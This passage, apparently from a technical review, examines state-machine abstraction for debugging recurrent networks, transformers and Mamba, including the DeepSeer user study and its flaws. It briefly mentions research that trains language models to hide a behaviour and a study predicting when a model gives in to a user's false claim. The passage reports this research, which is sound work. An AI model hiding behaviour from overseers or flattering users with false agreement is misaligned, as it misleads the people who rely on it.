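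These theorems are about the worst case and don't directly cover classifiers such as Alice's. They don't rule out extracting a good machine from a particular network, but they are why researchers estimate agreement from samples. If a machine and a network agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen texts, we can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03 per cent of texts of that kind. This estimate doesn't apply to unusual inputs, such as those the email network got wrong.

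### Testing the groups by changing the hidden state

The state machine and the network can agree on ordinary texts for different reasons. A state diagram implies that the network treats the hidden states in a group as interchangeable. A causal test would check this by changing the hidden state and observing what the network does next, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

The simplest version is a swap. Find two openings, $u$ and $v$, that end in the same abstract state. Let the network read $u$, replace its hidden state with the one it had after $v$, and let it read some continuation $w$. A GRU carries everything forward in its hidden state, so the result is the same as its output on the text $v$ followed by $w$. A developer can therefore make the swap by joining pieces of text, without touching the hidden state at all. The group passes if

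$$R(uw) = R(vw)$$

for nearly all the openings and continuations tried. The toy network's Positive group fails for "great" and "great great" when the continuation is "dull".

If 92 per cent of the network's answers are positive, two unrelated texts receive the same label about 85 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore compare the pass rate with the rate for the same swaps between openings from different groups. If those swaps pass almost as often, the groups are of little use for predicting how the network will treat the rest of a text.

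A more demanding test replaces the hidden state after every word with a typical member of its group. The network still computes each update, but it can no longer use differences between hidden states in the same group. In the toy network, with typical values of −1, 0 and 1, this produces exactly the three-state machine, and agreement with the unaltered network on ten-word reviews falls to 53 per cent. For DeepSeer, the same test would measure whether 40 states hold enough information for the network to update correctly from one word to the next, which the published consistency scores probably don't measure.

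The replacement has to be a hidden state that the network could reach. A group's centre is an average, and DeepSeer's centres have only 20 of the original 256 dimensions, so a vector rebuilt from one might cause strange behaviour unrelated to the grouping. Using the recorded hidden state closest to the centre would avoid this.

Alice could investigate "quarters" with a swap, replacing the hidden state just before that word with one recorded immediately after a fresh insult, then running the network from that word onward. If her network is a GRU, she can do this in DeepSeer's text box by typing the opening of another insulting comment, followed by "quarters" and the rest of the original. If the prediction still turns positive at "quarters", the word can override even a recent insult, which points to a spurious cue. If it stays negative, the original insults had probably faded before the network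 reached the word. She should try several openings, since one insult may be stronger than another.

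## Do people debug better with a state diagram?

The method also needs testing on people, because a state diagram could match its network perfectly and still not help anyone find a fault. Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeer with LIME, which scores the words of one text by their effect on the prediction. Participants explained errors much better with DeepSeer. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the state diagram, and nobody went on to repair a network.

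### The participants and their tasks

The 28 participants were master's and doctoral students at the University of Alberta. All of them knew basic machine learning, but 12 had less than a year's experience with recurrent networks, and 25 had never used a debugging tool for deep learning. Fourteen used DeepSeer and the other 14 used LIME. Nobody used both, because each session took about an hour and Wang and colleagues thought two hours would exhaust people.

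Each participant worked on either the GRU classifier for Quora questions or the one for AG News topics. After a five-minute video and five minutes of practice, participants had 30 minutes to explore the network and write down how it behaved, what bugs it had and how they would improve it. They then had ten minutes to explain why the network had misclassified five texts.

The LIME group had a similar web page with the same searchable table of texts, but no state diagram or pattern list. Wang and colleagues don't say whether this table kept the colours that mark intermediate predictions in DeepSeer.

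### The results

| Measure | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, per person | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Correct fault-causing words named, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Wrong words named, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Time spent exploring the network | 27 min 53 s | 28 min 19 s |
| Time spent on the five errors | 9 min 9 s | 9 min 25 s |
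| Mental demand, median on a scale of 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |

All of these differences, except the ones in time, are very unlikely to be due to chance. The similar times mean little, because both groups used nearly all the time they had.

In the DeepSeer group, 84 per cent of the words users wrote down were correct, compared with 38 per cent in the LIME group. Both groups named between five and six words per person, so DeepSeer users did not do better simply by listing more words.

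Some DeepSeer users also described errors as a sequence of events. One wrote that "football" had led the network to predict sports, but it switched to world news at "UK" and kept predicting that. No LIME user explained an error this way. Five DeepSeer users and two LIME users noticed that the network forgot earlier words and suggested adding attention. That difference is weak evidence, since chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 38 per cent of the time.

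LIME users explained fewer than half of the errors correctly, but their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly from those of DeepSeer users.

The DeepSeer group also rated the tool's features:

| Feature | Users who found it useful | Median rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate predictions | 14 of 14 | 7 |
| Searching for similar texts | Most | 7 |
| State diagram | 11 of 14 | 6 |
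| Pattern list | 9 of 14 | 6 |

Only seven of the 14 found it useful to interact with the diagram, for example by clicking on a state to see its words. Four found the diagram at least slightly overwhelming. Still, 13 said they would like to use DeepSeer in future, and the other was neutral.

Five users asked for more statistics, such as a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network mistakes each label for each of the others. One insight that Wang and colleagues quote is that the news network often confused business with science. A confusion matrix would show this without access to hidden states.

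### Who decided which answers were right

Two of the paper's authors decided on the correct explanations for the five errors by inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data. They then compared participants' answers with their own. This procedure favours DeepSeer over LIME, because only DeepSeer's users could see a summary of those hidden states.

The "quarters" comment shows how a LIME user could lose marks unfairly. The intermediate prediction turns positive at that word, so someone who inspects the hidden states would probably name "quarters" as the cause. But suppose the final prediction stayed positive without "quarters" because later words had the same effect. LIME would then give "quarters" a low score, and a LIME user who named another word would be marked wrong for an answer that might be right. Replacing each suspected word and rerunning the network would settle such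 cases, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing this.

They attribute the LIME group's wrong words to LIME's linear model, which can misrepresent the network. Four of the 14 LIME users questioned the words it highlighted. LIME's trouble with negation makes this explanation plausible, but the answer key could also explain some of the wrong words.

The same two authors judged the insights from the exploration task, and counted an insight as correct only if both agreed. They agreed closely on these answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but they could still have shared a bias. Wang and colleagues don't say that the judges were unaware of which tool each person had used, and answers that mentioned abstract states would have revealed it anyway.

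Suggestions for improving the network counted as useful if they addressed the causes of observed errors and if machine-learning researchers generally accept them as effective. A suggestion such as "add attention" could therefore earn credit without anyone retraining the network to test it.

### LIME as the opponent

LIME explains one prediction at a time, while the exploration task was about the network as a whole. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison of global explanations. Only two LIME users said anything about the network's overall behaviour.

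LIME's inventors had proposed a partial solution, which is to show people a small set of texts that together cover the most important words. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of text $i$. The importance of a word across all the texts is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

The method looks for the $B$ texts whose explanations together include words with the greatest total importance, counting each word once. It adds one text at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most. Wang and colleagues don't mention giving the LIME group this feature.

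Explaining five individual errors is a fairer task for LIME, and DeepSeer still did much better. But the study had no third group with only the table of texts, so part of the gap could come from LIME's explanations misleading people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's answers with an explanation, with no explanation, or with an uninformative heatmap. People given the uninformative heatmap did worse than those given no explanation.

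The closest tools to compare against would have been LSTMVis and RNNVis, which also show hidden states. Wang and colleagues tried several times to run them on their networks, but both depend on obsolete versions of machine-learning software. They considered rewriting the tools beyond the scope of their work.

### Was it the diagram that helped?

Nobody in the study used DeepSeer without the state diagram, so the diagram's contribution is unknown. The intermediate predictions, which were the highest-rated debugging aid, don't require grouping any hidden states.

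Participants could have reached several of the quoted insights from those colours alone. One participant observed that the network often began with the right prediction and then went in the wrong direction. The account of "football" and "UK" mentions states, but the same change from sports to world news would also show in the intermediate predictions.

Separating the results by network gives a small clue:

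| Network | Explanations with DeepSeer | Explanations with LIME | Texts on which abstraction and network disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3% |
| AG News topics | 4.3 | 1.1 | 14% |

DeepSeer users did as well on the AG News articles as on the questions, even though the abstract states match the network less well on AG News. We would expect this if they relied mainly on the intermediate predictions, which come directly from the network, rather than the states. However, each of the four groups had only about seven people, and the five news articles may have been easier to explain from the colours than the five questions.

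Wang and colleagues credit the combination of global and local explanations, and they suggest a future study that disables individual features to find out which matter. They acknowledge that they tested only text classifiers and had no access to professional developers. DeepSeer users with more experience of recurrent networks did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. With only two to five people at each level of experience, the study could not have detected a moderate difference.

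### Earlier tests with known faults

LIME performed well in its inventors' own studies, one of which measured how well people could repair a model. The studies used the classifier that tells posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by irrelevant words in the headers, along with a second version trained on cleaned data. On newsgroup posts, the original was 94 per cent accurate and the cleaned version 89 per cent. On 1,638 web pages about religion, the original was 57 per cent accurate and the cleaned version 69 per cent. After seeing explanations of both versions, most people recruited online correctly chose the cleaned one as better for real use.

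In the repair study, ten people with no machine-learning training marked words that the original classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier without each person's marked words, then gave each of the ten new versions to five more people. After a third round, they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved greatly after about 11 minutes of human work per classifier. No group chose words without LIME, so the study shows that people could repair the classifier with explanations, but not how much the explanations helped.

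Wang and colleagues cite a third study, in which 27 graduate students examined a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Twelve students mentioned the snow before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, and the study had no comparison group that saw the pictures twice without explanations.

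In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found that people used explanation tools much less critically. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They had planted several flaws in the data. For instance, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions spiked at 38. Participants used either SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, or a model designed to be readable without such a tool.

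On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the study's six issues, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant saw that an age of 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, didn't know why, and decided that it made sense.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, some of whom saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. Compared with those who saw the correct charts, these participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it and no less confident in the explanations. DeepSeer's users could make the same mistake. A developer could easily invent a reason why "hypocrisy" and "suck it up" share three states, whether or not the network treats them alike.

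Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people reject faulty models. Their 54 participants played the role of quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. They saw photographs, the model's predictions, and heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five versions of the model:

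| Model | Gradient heatmaps | Smoothed gradient heatmaps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the background instead of the dog | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, mainly because of its wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps. They were less sure about the model that had learned the background, even though most said its heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues point out that anyone who recognises dog breeds can judge the predictions directly, so people might rely more on explanations in an unfamiliar task. DeepSeer's participants already knew the five predictions were wrong and only had to explain them.

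Faults are harder to find when developers don't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that explanations have often exposed spurious cues that people already suspected, but have trouble revealing unexpected ones. DeepSeer's pattern list could help with unexpected cues because it searches the whole training set. The user study didn't test this, since it didn't include a planted cue for participants to discover.

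### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies ask people to rate how well they understand or trust a model, but these ratings are a poor measure of debugging. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a language model's written explanation to a chart raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on a five-point scale. But higher trust is a bad result if the model is faulty. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who better understood charts of biased models trusted those models less, because they noticed the bias.

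People may also like explanations least when the model is wrong, which is when developers need them most. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that participants rated explanations as much more helpful for correct predictions than for errors. So it is encouraging that DeepSeer's users were enthusiastic about intermediate predictions, but their enthusiasm can't replace the measured results.

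Among the studies that measured performance, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, found a good way to set the right answers without depending on any explanation tool. They deliberately trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data and compared it with a version trained on all the data. They treated the ranges of temperature, wind speed and other inputs where the two differed most as the weak model's errors.

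The 42 participants saw charts of how each input affected the prediction, with help from either a chatbot or a page of written answers. They identified the faulty range in about 33 per cent of questions, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The chatbot made no measurable difference. Participants also predicted rentals more accurately than the model did, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with 121. No one worked without the charts, so some of that advantage could have come from common sense about the weather.

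Interactive, step-by-step displays have helped people check the reasoning of language models. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people using several interactive formats judged the reasoning more accurately and were better at locating the faulty step than people reading plain text. These displays are closer to DeepSeer's intermediate predictions than to its state diagram. Finding the faulty step may not explain the error, though. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents another visual tool for such reasoning, and one participant commented that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Other users complained that the many links between steps made the display too complex, much as some DeepSeer users found the state diagram overwhelming.

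The largest recent benefit comes from a tool that names the probable fault instead of leaving the developer to infer it from a picture. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) found that 21 developers chose the right repair for faulty transformers 57 per cent of the time without help and 83 per cent of the time with the tool. In a separate test on 11 real faults from public code, the tool detected eight and identified the exact cause of four. These faults were mistakes in code, such as training parts of a model that no longer affected its output, so the result may not carry over to spurious cues in training data.

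### A fair trial

A better test of DeepSeer would start with faults that the organisers had planted, so that the right answers did not depend on anyone's reading of the hidden states. They could prepare four versions of Alice's comment classifier:

- **A spurious cue:** They add "quarters" to many positive training comments.
- **Wrong labels:** They reverse the labels of comments about one subject.
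- **Lost memory:** They insert a coding error that clears the hidden state after every 20 words.
- **No planted fault:** They leave the network alone, to find out how often people report a fault that isn't there.

Each fault would have to affect the network without being obvious to a reader. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) recommends that a planted cue be strong enough for the model to learn but still look natural in the data. The organisers could check that the network had learned the cue by inserting "quarters" into negative comments and counting how many predictions changed.

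They would then give participants different versions of the tool:

| Version | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Table of texts and text box only | How well people do without explanations |
| The same, with intermediate predictions | The benefit of stepping through a text without grouping hidden states |
| Complete DeepSeer | The benefit of the whole tool |
| DeepSeer without the state diagram | What the diagram adds to the other features |
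| DeepSeer without the pattern list | What the list adds |
| DeepSeer without intermediate predictions | What they add |
| DeepSeer with colours and words shuffled among the states | Whether people need a correct diagram or are just as satisfied with a wrong one |

Removing one feature at a time can underestimate the value of features that overlap. If both the diagram and the coloured words show that the prediction changed at "quarters", removing either one might make no difference. The second version in the table would help because it starts with very little and adds a single feature.

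The main outcome should be whether people repair the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines debugging utility as the chance that people fix an error with an explanation minus the chance that they fix it without one.

For a trained model, "fixed" is often a matter of degree. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead scores a developer's work by the repaired model's accuracy on test data. Each participant in the trial could have the same budget, such as 200 new labelled comments and one change to the code. The organisers would retrain the network with those changes and calculate

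$$\text{share repaired} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

where each $a$ is the accuracy on new comments that trigger the fault, and "clean" means a network trained without it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 82 per cent and the clean network scores 90, the participant has repaired 60 per cent of the damage. Accuracy on other comments should not fall. The organisers should train several networks for each repair, because results vary with the random start, and also compare each repair with 200 randomly chosen comments.

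Such a trial would need more people than the DeepSeer study had. Suppose developers fix 40 per cent of faults without the diagram and 60 per cent with it. If each person tries to fix one fault, a study needs nearly 100 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 14 people per version, the chance is about one in five. Testing all seven versions would take almost 700 people, so a practical trial might begin with just the complete tool and the version without the diagram. It could also have each person debug several networks, on different days to avoid one exhausting session.

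Success at finding planted faults might not predict success at finding natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this concern about tests that train language models to hide a behaviour and then measure how much a tool helps to uncover it. The trial should therefore include some ordinary errors, such as the comment with "quarters". The organisers would need to establish the causes of these errors, by replacing suspected words and retraining the network, before showing them to participants.

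## Does the method work on transformers and state-space models?

Alice's classifier is a recurrent network, but a developer starting the same project today would probably use a transformer. The grouping procedure still runs on a transformer, because it needs only a sequence of vectors, but the resulting diagram is harder to interpret. A GRU's next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next word, so an arrow between two groups represents a step the network takes. In a transformer, no single vector is enough, together with the next word, to determine the next vector.

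### What there is to group

A transformer gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own vector in every layer. Attention lets each token draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the model's memory is the key-value cache, which stores results for the whole text so far. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this growing store with the fixed-size state of a recurrent model. Two texts can produce nearly the same vector at one token and very different vectors at the next, because attention may draw on an earlier passage where the texts differ.

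In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) group the vectors just before the output layer. They argue that a transformer computes each state from the whole sequence instead of updating the previous state. An arrow in the transformer's diagram therefore shows only that one group tends to follow another.

Some faults also have different causes in different architectures. In Alice's GRU, the insults could fade because every later word alters the hidden state. In a left-to-right transformer, the vectors for the insults stay in the cache unchanged, so if the prediction drifted back to positive, the model would be giving them too little weight. The two traces might look identical, although only the GRU needs to retain information better.

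State-space models such as Mamba do have a recurrent state. In each layer,

$$h_t = \exp(\Delta_t A) \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t \odot x_t$$

where $A$ is learned, and the layer computes $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ from the current input $x_t$. A short convolution has already mixed the last few tokens into $x_t$. The state is large, even in small models. The six-layer Mamba that Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained has 8,192 state numbers per layer, or 49,152 in total, compared with 256 in DeepSeer's GRUs.

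### LUNA: binding states to truthfulness

In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply state abstraction to large language models. They recorded the layer outputs for every token in three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 131,072 numbers per token (32 layers of 4,096).

LUNA then follows the familiar steps of shortening the vectors with principal component analysis and grouping them with a grid, k-means or a Gaussian mixture. The grids use 3 to 10 components, and the clustering methods use 512 to 2,048 components and 200 to 600 groups. Next, LUNA fits either a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model, which treats the abstract states as noisy signs of a second, unobserved set of states. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of these settings.

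They also attach a property of interest to the states, a step they call semantics binding. For truthfulness, the value $\theta(q)$ of a state $q$ is the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it. A new answer with the trace $q_1, \dots, q_n$ gets the score

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \theta(q_t)$$

In one example, a model wrongly answers that water vapour is denser than air. The answer scores 0.04, and the state at "denser" has a value of 0.01, so Song and colleagues conclude that the model became abnormal at that word. This conclusion is too strong because every token in a false answer counts as false, including the harmless ones. The low value may only mean that answers containing comparisons were often wrong.

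The score also ignores the order of the states, so the transitions in the Markov chain don't affect it. LUNA does score transitions by their probability for two other tasks, detecting adversarial inputs and detecting sentences rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's. It assumes that unusual inputs lead to unlikely transitions.

The table uses the same detection score as the DeepStellar experiments, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

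| Task | Model | Average over settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca | 55% | 65% |
| Unusual style | Llama 2 | 63% | 85% |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca | 59% | 83% |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama 2 | 62% | 80% |
| False answers to questions | Alpaca | 67% | 71% |
| False answers to questions | Llama 2 | 64% | 69% |
| Faulty code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama | 69% | 90% |

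Even the averages overstate how well the method works, because they cover only the settings in which normal and abnormal cases had significantly different transition probabilities. Those made up between 20 and 64 per cent of the settings, depending on the task. The best scores are the highest of many attempts, and HumanEval has only 164 problems. The five best settings for every task used a Markov chain, so the extra layer of hidden states did not help.

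### Grouping the steps of a written argument

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and it can run to thousands of tokens. Several researchers therefore group whole sentences or steps, which makes the trace shorter and easier to read.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions. If the rows of $X_t$ are the token vectors of step $t$, they compute

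$$G_t = G_{t-1} + X_t^\top X_t$$

and represent the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of $G_t$. K-means sorts the steps into five states, and counting gives a Markov chain. Yu and colleagues then read the steps in each state and named them by hand, with labels such as "Problem Framing" and "Answer Synthesis". As a check, they showed that the states tend to occur at different points in the reasoning.

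That check is weak because the representation depends on position. Each step adds to $G_t$, so its eigenvalues never fall, and their sum grows with every token. K-means would tend to separate early steps from late ones regardless of their content. The state names are also doubtful. Yu and colleagues report that the typical path runs from scenario description through option evaluation to answer synthesis, but in their ranking by position these states come fourth, fifth and third.

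Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, group steps by how the model's vectors move. They take one vector per sentence, from its last token in a single layer, and train an encoder that places neighbouring sentences close together. They then fit a switching dynamical system, in which each state $k$ has its own linear rule for the next encoded vector:

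$$z_{t+1} = A_k z_t + b_k + \text{noise}$$

Two sentences with similar vectors can therefore belong to different states if different rules best describe what follows them. Grouping by rule suits a continuum better than cutting it into cells, since a state can describe steady movement along a line.

Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained further for reasoning. In the table, each cell gives the base model first:

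| Models | States in effective use | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence hardly changed in two of the four pairs. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the distance in the last column, which rose in all four, but it adds almost nothing to the other two columns. If a model uses $K$ states equally, stays in each with probability $p$, and otherwise moves to one of the others at random, the distance is $p - 1/K$. This formula reproduces all eight published values to within 0.02, so the distances are not evidence of a richer pattern of arrows between different states.

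The states do depend on the order of the reasoning. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, persistence fell sharply and the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule. They also used the states to choose which of four attempts at a problem to finish. Their method stops each attempt at a quarter of its allowed length and continues only the most promising. Together with some fresh attempts, this beat a majority vote over several answers in 11 of 12 tests, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain, 12.5 points, is unreliable because the majority vote's score had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The selection rule also combines the states with a separate measure of reasoning quality, so it is unclear how much the states contributed.

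### Learning a summary before grouping

A more direct answer to the missing memory vector is to train a second network to produce one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, take the vectors of all tokens so far from a middle layer, $x_t$, and train an encoder $f$ to compress them into 128 numbers, $z_t = f(x_t)$. A predictor $T$ learns at the same time to forecast the next summary from the current one. Training minimises

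$$\lVert T(f(x_t)) - \bar f(x_{t+1}) \rVert_1$$

where $\bar f$ is a slowly updated copy of $f$, which helps to stop the encoder from giving every text the same summary. The loss rewards summaries that are enough to predict the next one, as the states of a state machine must be.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the encoder on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it solved mathematics problems. They used k-means to divide the summaries into 64 states, merged these into 12 groups, and had another language model name the groups from example passages. In one solution, the trace moves from setting up the problem to manipulating symbols. It repeatedly leaves the symbol-manipulation group for one that contains remarks such as "Wait, we already added 6", and ends with checks and a final answer.

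Ustaomeroglu and Qu also applied k-means to the raw hidden vectors of the same layer and to versions shortened by principal component analysis, which is close to DeepSeer's method. The resulting groups changed at seemingly arbitrary tokens and mostly reflected individual words. This is probably the most useful result here for anyone who wants to apply DeepSeer to a transformer, although they judged it mainly by inspecting traces.

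They also compared the learned groups numerically with sparse autoencoders. One language model described the course of the reasoning from the text, another described it from only the sequence of groups or features, and a panel of models rated how well the descriptions agreed. Across 100 solutions, the learned groups scored 5.74 out of 10, a sparse autoencoder that favors slowly changing features scored 4.86, and an ordinary one scored 3.52. No people took part, so these scores don't show that a developer would find the traces useful.

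Unlike Wang and colleagues, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their states by changing the model's hidden vectors. The model normally adds the numbers from 1 to 11 one at a time, but when they moved its hidden vectors towards a state named "known formula retrieval", it used the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead. In a broader test, steering towards a state associated with resolving ambiguities had the expected effect on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 for steering with a sparse autoencoder. But for the sum from 1 to 61, the model used the formula however they steered it.

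The states that emerged without labels were worse at predicting a particular fault. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict from the first 5 to 10 per cent of a response whether the model would give in to a user's false claim. The unlabelled summary did better than chance, but it beat the other methods they compared only after they added examples of this behaviour to the encoder's training, which a developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong can't do.

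### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true states of a model that solves mathematics problems, so Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on seven regular languages, whose correct machines are known, and tried to recover those machines. They used the query method of Weiss and colleagues, extended to more than two labels. For the six languages that the transformers could learn, it found exactly the right machine in 17 of 18 runs.

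The method failed on the seventh task, parity. Unlike the recurrent network that solved parity at any length, the transformers never learned it beyond the length of their training strings. On strings of 100 symbols, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers' final predictions only about half the time.

As with the machines of Omlin and Giles, a correct machine can fail to show the network's mistakes. For one language, Adriaensen and Maene recovered the correct machine in all three runs, although the transformers got 5 per cent of the final predictions wrong on long strings.

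The method did expose faults in how researchers score such models. One common measure counts a valid string as correct if the model marks every symbol in the string as allowed. A model that allowed every symbol everywhere would score perfectly. Adriaensen and Maene found perfect scores for transformers that had learned the wrong language.

Text is less predictable than these languages, so a test with randomness is closer to the real problem. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, generated sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol. He grouped one layer's vectors with k-means, counted the transitions and compared the resulting table $\hat T$ with the true one, $T$:

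$$\frac{1}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \sum_{j=1}^{4} T_{ij} \ln \frac{T_{ij}}{\hat T_{ij}}$$

A perfect match scores 0. X varied how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state, and repeated the analysis with an untrained transformer and with shuffled state labels.

| Symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
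| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, an untrained network gives almost the same transition table as the trained one, so a diagram of that table can mislead even though it looks convincing next to shuffled labels. The untrained network's vectors still reflect the latest symbols, which are enough to identify the state. Training improved the transition structure only in the middle row.

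X treats the last row as a case where the state diagram fails, but these networks may have learned too little to have much to group. Their prediction loss averaged 0.019 above the lowest possible. With X's symbol probabilities, a predictor that ignored the sequence and always gave the symbols' overall frequencies would do at least as well. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the method works on networks that have learned their task.

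X also swapped vectors between sequences. When the symbols clearly revealed the state, replacing a vector with one from a different group changed the prediction by 0.236 on average, compared with 0.009 for one from the same group. In the middle case, the figures were 0.080 and 0.007. The groups therefore matter to the immediate prediction, but these swaps don't show whether the model would still treat two sequences in the same group alike many symbols later. X states that the results don't support any claim about state machines in the largest language models.

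Developers can test the longer-term effect on ordinary text by swapping openings, as they would for a GRU, because joining pieces of text doesn't require access to the model's memory.

### State-space models

Mamba looks like a better candidate for a state diagram because it updates a fixed-size state. But its equation suggests a continuum, at least in the first layer. If two texts differ at the start and then continue with the same words, the difference $d_t$ between their first-layer states soon follows

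$$d_t = \exp(\Delta_t A) \odot d_{t-1}$$

The entries of $A$ are negative, so each part of the difference shrinks by some factor at every word. This layer cannot pull the two states into a common group or push them into separate ones. Later layers can behave in more complicated ways because their inputs also depend on the earlier text.

Recent studies of Mamba look for meaningful features rather than count transitions between groups. Roy and colleagues trained a Mamba model on about 21 years of share prices to predict returns, then looked for market regimes inside it. They used a hidden Markov model fitted to four market indicators to label each day as a rising, falling or sideways market. In an earlier version of the work, a sparse autoencoder's features identified these regimes with a perfect F1 score of 1.00 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

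The perfect score was an artefact. Three of the network's inputs overlapped with the indicators that defined the regimes, and an extra output had trained the network to name the regime. Roy and colleagues removed both:

| Source of the regime prediction | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Mamba features, original set-up | 1.00 |
| Mamba features, after the corrections | 0.398 |
| Raw inputs, with a simple linear classifier | 0.435 |
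| Features of an untrained Mamba | 0.364 |

Either flaw alone produced a score of no more than about 0.40, so the perfect score required both. Roy and colleagues withdrew their earlier findings, including the claim that one layer detected crises. That layer's gate values had seemed to differ between rising and falling markets, but after the corrections the difference was about 1 per cent in every layer.

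Developers can make the same mistake with state diagrams. If they train a network to output a label and then colour its groups by that label, they should expect clean colours. DeepSeer's red and blue nodes are coloured this way. They help a developer follow a prediction, but they aren't evidence that the network has learned a concept it wasn't trained to output.

A missing control also weakens the main result of *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. The paper matches each sparse-autoencoder feature of a small Mamba with the most similar feature of a small transformer and counts 99.98 per cent of them as aligned. Similarity is the number of tokens where both features are active, divided by the number where at least one is. The threshold for alignment was 0.35, and the best pair reached only 0.41. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55 per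 cent of tokens would score 0.38 by chance, so the result means little without a comparison with random pairs. The study also used the vectors passed between layers, not Mamba's recurrent state.

Mohan and colleagues then modified a Mamba with 130 million parameters. Their measurements had suggested a bottleneck in layer 20, where information seemed to pass through a narrow set of parameters, so they multiplied selected activations in that layer by 2 or 5. This kind of change improved results by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence for a narrow bottleneck, because the procedure selected 668 of the layer's 768 components. They also built a modified Mamba that did better on long texts, but it included seven changes at once. Their analysis condenses each text into a weighted sum of its hidden states, so it gives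 developers no trace to step through.

### Changing the vectors in InTraVisTo

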